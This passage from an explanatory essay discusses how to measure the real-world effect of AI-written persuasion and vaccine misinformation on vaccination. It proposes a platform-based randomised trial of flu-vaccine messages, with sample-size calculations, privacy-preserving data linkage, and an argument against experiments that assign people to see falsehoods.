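Researchers paid participants in the AI experiments for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the same engagement may be hard to get elsewhere, and that vaccination demands more than the actions they measured. On YouTube, where viewers could skip after five seconds, only 41% in the average county watched ten seconds of Trump's endorsement.

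If a chatbot conversation raises vaccination by five percentage points among people who have one, and 1% of people who see the link in a feed start a conversation, the average effect on people who see the link is 0.05 percentage points. In the Chinese trial, teachers and coordinators got 81% of parents to use the chatbot, and much of the trial's effect depended on that uptake.

AI's advantage over human persuaders is also unlikely to carry over to single posts, because it came from fitting many claims into one conversation and a short post has no room for them. In a feed, AI's advantage would more plausibly come from the number of posts it can produce and the number of people it can answer at once. Participants also signed or donated within minutes, while people who see a post may not pass a pharmacy for several days, by which time some of the effect has gone.

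The results apply more directly to chatbots that people choose to consult than to social-media feeds, because chatbot users are already paying attention. But most chatbots are not instructed to persuade anyone. The results are still relevant to measuring the effects of feeds. If attitudes are a poor guide to which messages make people sign a petition, they are probably no better at predicting which posts deter people from getting vaccinated.

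### A study that would work

A practical study would test accurate, helpful vaccine messages on a social-media platform and count vaccinations in official records. Flu vaccination suits this design because millions of people decide about it within a few months every autumn. The study would randomly assign users to see no vaccine message, messages written by people, or messages written by a model. Comparing the groups would estimate the effect of an AI-written message against no message and against a human-written one, but not the effect of living in a world where AI text is easy to produce.

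Each group that sees messages needs dozens of them. With only one text per group, any difference in effect could come from the particular texts rather than from who wrote them. Health professionals should check every message beforehand, because the models' accuracy varied widely in the canvasser study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The number of users needed in each group follows from the same 2.8 standard errors as before:

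users per group = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares vaccinated in the two groups. The table assumes that 20% of people get a flu vaccine within two months without any message, and that a message raises this to 20.5% among those who see it.

| Comparison | Difference to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Message or none, everyone sees it | 0.5 points | 101,000 |
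| Message or none, 40% see it, all users analysed | 0.2 points | 630,000 |
| The same, but only users who would see it analysed | 0.5 points | 253,000 |
| AI-written or human-written, everyone sees it | 0.1 points | 2.6 million |

The third row shows the value of good exposure logs. The platform records each time it shows the message and, in the comparison group, each time it would have shown it. Researchers can then exclude people who never opened the app from both groups. If they excluded people who hadn't seen the message only from the treated group, they would compare active users with everyone and lose the benefit of randomisation.

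Randomising counties cannot give this precision. With the standard error from Larsen and colleagues' trial, reliably detecting an effect of 50 doses per county would take about 19 times as many counties, or nearly 20,000 treated ones, and the United States has roughly 3,100 in total. Randomising individuals can give enough precision but misses the influence that one person's decision has on friends and family. Randomising small neighbourhoods is a compromise. With 50 users in each and a correlation of 0.01 between neighbours' decisions, the sample size in the first row of the table rises by about half, to 151,000.

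Researchers can link the data without seeing anyone's medical history. The platform can send the health agency a coded list of users and their groups, and the agency can match it to the vaccination register and return only the number vaccinated in each group. The same list also allows a check, since the groups should not differ in vaccinations given before the first message. If the register misses 10% of vaccinations in every group, the measured difference shrinks by a tenth and the study needs about 14% more users.

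### Why nobody should be assigned to see falsehoods

The most direct experiment would show false claims about vaccines to a random half of users and count the missed vaccinations, but no ethics board should approve it. Survey experiments can correct a falsehood minutes after showing it, because they measure only what people say. An experiment on behaviour would have to leave the falsehood uncorrected until the chance to be vaccinated had passed, so it would measure its effect by the vaccinations it caused people to miss. Consent does not solve this problem. A parent can accept a risk on their own behalf, but an unvaccinated child can infect a baby whose family never consented. Correcting people afterwards may not fully work either, since some effects on political opinions were still detectable after ten months.

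Testing helpful messages raises fewer difficulties, provided the comparison group loses nothing it would otherwise have had. Hou and colleagues gave parents in the comparison group access to the chatbot after the trial. But a trial of helpful messages cannot fully replace a trial of harmful ones, because a message that gets people to a clinic may work differently from one that keeps them away.

Tests that platforms run for their own purposes can fill part of that gap. Platforms often test a ranking change on a random sample of users before they adopt it. If the change reduces how often people see false vaccine claims, and the company has kept its logs, researchers can compare recorded vaccinations between users who got the change and users who didn't. Nobody sees more false claims than they would have seen anyway. Dividing the difference in vaccinations by the difference in false claims seen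 gives the effect per claim, as with the Fox News instrument but with real random assignment.

The samples must be large. Suppose the change removes two false claims per user over two months, and each claim would have lowered the chance of vaccination by 0.05 percentage points. Detecting the resulting difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 2.5 million users in each group. A large platform has that many users, but it would also have to agree to the comparison before anyone knows the result, submit it to an independent ethics board, and give the change to everyone as soon as it is clear that the change prevents harm.
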